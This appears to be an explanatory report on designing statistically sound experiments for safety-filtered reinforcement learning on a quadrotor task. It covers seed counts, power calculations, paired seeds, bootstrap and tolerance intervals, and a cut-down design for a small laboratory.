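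Patterson and colleagues found a real case with the same odds. When they trained deep Q-learning on a simple navigation task, about 5 per cent of runs did very badly, so a set of ten runs would include no such failure about 60 per cent of the time.

Researchers who make a claim about the training method have to use the number of seeds as their sample size. According to the interval given in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), an outcome that occurs in none of 50 seeds could still have a probability as high as 7.1 per cent for a new seed. An engineer who will deploy only one controller can avoid this problem by testing that controller 30,000 times.

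### How many training runs can show a difference in return

In the quadrotor study, the best filtered learner led the best penalised baseline by 3.8 points of return, and the standard deviations were 14.0 and 14.4, or about 14.2. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80 per cent probability, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=2\times 2.8^2\times\left(\frac{14.2}{3.8}\right)^2\approx 220$$

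runs. Because the difference enters as a square, detecting half of it would take four times as many runs.

The figure of 220 is only illustrative, because the formula requires the spread between training runs, and the published standard deviation combines variation from seeds and starting states. If researchers average each run over the same 100 starting states, easy and hard starts affect both arms in much the same way. If seeds account for a quarter of the published variance, the standard deviation between runs would be 7.1 and each arm would need only 55 runs.

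*Pairing* can reduce the number further. Researchers give run 1 of every arm the same seed, do the same for run 2 and so on, then analyse the differences within pairs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses this method with 50 shared seeds. If the correlation between paired returns is $\rho$, the number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=(1-\rho)\,n .$$

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 220 runs per arm to 110, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce them to 44. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because two runs with the same seed begin with the same network but can diverge after the filter first intervenes. Sharing starting states in tests helps more dependably than sharing seeds in training.

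A pilot study can measure the spread of the paired differences, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. The result is a rough estimate, because the true standard deviation could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured in ten pairs. The number of runs needed could therefore be anywhere from half to more than three times the number calculated from the pilot.

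In the design with ten arms, four filtered arms each have an unfiltered counterpart with the same penalty and resets, so their runs can be pooled to estimate the filter's average effect. With 55 seeds per arm, this gives 220 filtered and 220 unfiltered runs, which is enough even with the larger standard deviation. But the average can mislead if the filter helps with a penalty and harms without one, as in the navigation experiment of Yang and colleagues. Testing whether the effect depends on the penalty takes four times as many runs for a difference of the same size, so researchers should always also show the four comparisons separately.

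The whole study would need 550 final runs and 500 tuning runs. If each run has a million steps, and a step takes 12 ms when the software has to calculate a correction and 2.5 ms otherwise (close to the published timings), training would take about 2,400 processor hours, or a little over three days with 32 runs in parallel.

A study that tests five claims has five chances of a false success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent error rate among the five claims and reports 99 per cent intervals, which raises the number of runs needed from 220 to about 330. A correction matters most if the researchers would advertise the method after any one success. They should name one main comparison for each claim before training begins, to limit the number of tests.

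### Intervals over seeds and the interquartile mean

A *bootstrap* interval shows how much an average could change with different seeds. The software draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculates the average. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range covering the middle 95 per cent of the averages. It must draw whole training runs or pairs of runs, because drawing single flights would treat 100 flights by one controller as 100 separate tests of the method. To compare two arms, it should calculate an interval for the difference between them, since their separate intervals can overlap even when the arms clearly differ.

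Published advice on the number of seeds varies widely. Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 Atari games and found that bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. A study of one quadrotor task can't pool results across tasks in this way. *Position* (2024) recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task, because its intervals missed the true value too often with fewer. In *CRAX*, the half-width of the interval fell from about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, then shrank slowly, and Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten seeds.

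These recommendations address different questions, since *CRAX* measured interval width and *Position* checked how often the intervals contained the true value. A narrow interval can miss the true value. On two *CRAX* tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

To reduce the influence of extreme runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They designed it for sets of tasks, where one very easy game can dominate an ordinary average. For a single task, it can hide the failures that matter. Suppose 16 of 20 runs reach a return of 214 and four stall at 30. The ordinary mean is 177, but the interquartile mean is 214, the same as if no run had stalled. Patterson and colleagues object to it for this reason when some runs fail badly.

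To support a claim of greater training stability, the experiment must report the share of runs that stalled and plot every run. The plot can be a *performance profile*, a curve that shows the fraction of runs whose return exceeds each value. Detecting a fall in stalled runs from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 200 runs with the filter and 200 without, which the experiment provides when the arms in each group are pooled.

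Comparing standard deviations requires many seeds. If the returns are roughly normal, five seeds per arm can show a difference only when one arm's standard deviation is more than three times the other's. With 50 seeds per arm, a ratio of about 1.3 is enough.

An engineer who will train only once can use a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a stated share of all future runs. Unlike an interval for the mean, it does not shrink to zero width as runs accumulate. With 46 runs, the range from the worst result to the best contains at least 90 per cent of future runs, with 95 per cent confidence.

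The main results should come from the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues rescored one Atari method using its maximum over several evaluations, as the paper on a rival method had done. The rival had appeared to be better, but the rescored method's score rose far above the rival's published result. If researchers also report the best checkpoint, they should choose it with one set of flights and score it with another, in every arm of the experiment.

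### What a small laboratory can drop

A laboratory with one desktop computer can reduce the experiment to two arms, both with safe resets and a correction penalty. During training, one arm executes the filtered action and the other executes the proposed action. Each arm needs 15 tuning runs (five settings with three seeds each) and 10 final runs with new seeds, for a total of 50 training runs. At the speeds assumed above, these would take about 21 hours on eight processor cores.

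This version can test whether filtering reduces violations during training and whether training with the filter makes a controller safer when it later runs without the filter. It cannot show what the penalty or the resets contribute, because both arms have them. It also cannot show greater training stability. If the standard deviation between runs is 7.1 points, ten seeds per arm can reliably detect only differences in return of about 9 points or more, which is too coarse to confirm or rule out a gain of 3.8 points.

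The laboratory can make other savings, each at the cost of a claim:

| What the laboratory drops | Claim it gives up |
|---|---|
| Disturbances | Robustness |
| Pushes and long hold flights | Closed-loop stability |
| Disturbances above the design bound | How the system behaves when the filter's assumptions fail |
| The predictive controller | That learning adds anything to the filter's model |
| The record of computing time | Faster training in hours, though not in interactions |
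| Unfiltered training | Every claim about the effect of training with a filter |

If the experiment has to be cut down, the flights with the filter off should be the last to go, because they need no extra training and run faster in a simulator than flights with the filter on. If the laboratory has a real quadrotor, it should choose the controllers to fly on it at random from the trained seeds. Flying only the best controller would show what the method can achieve, but not what an engineer should expect from the next training run.
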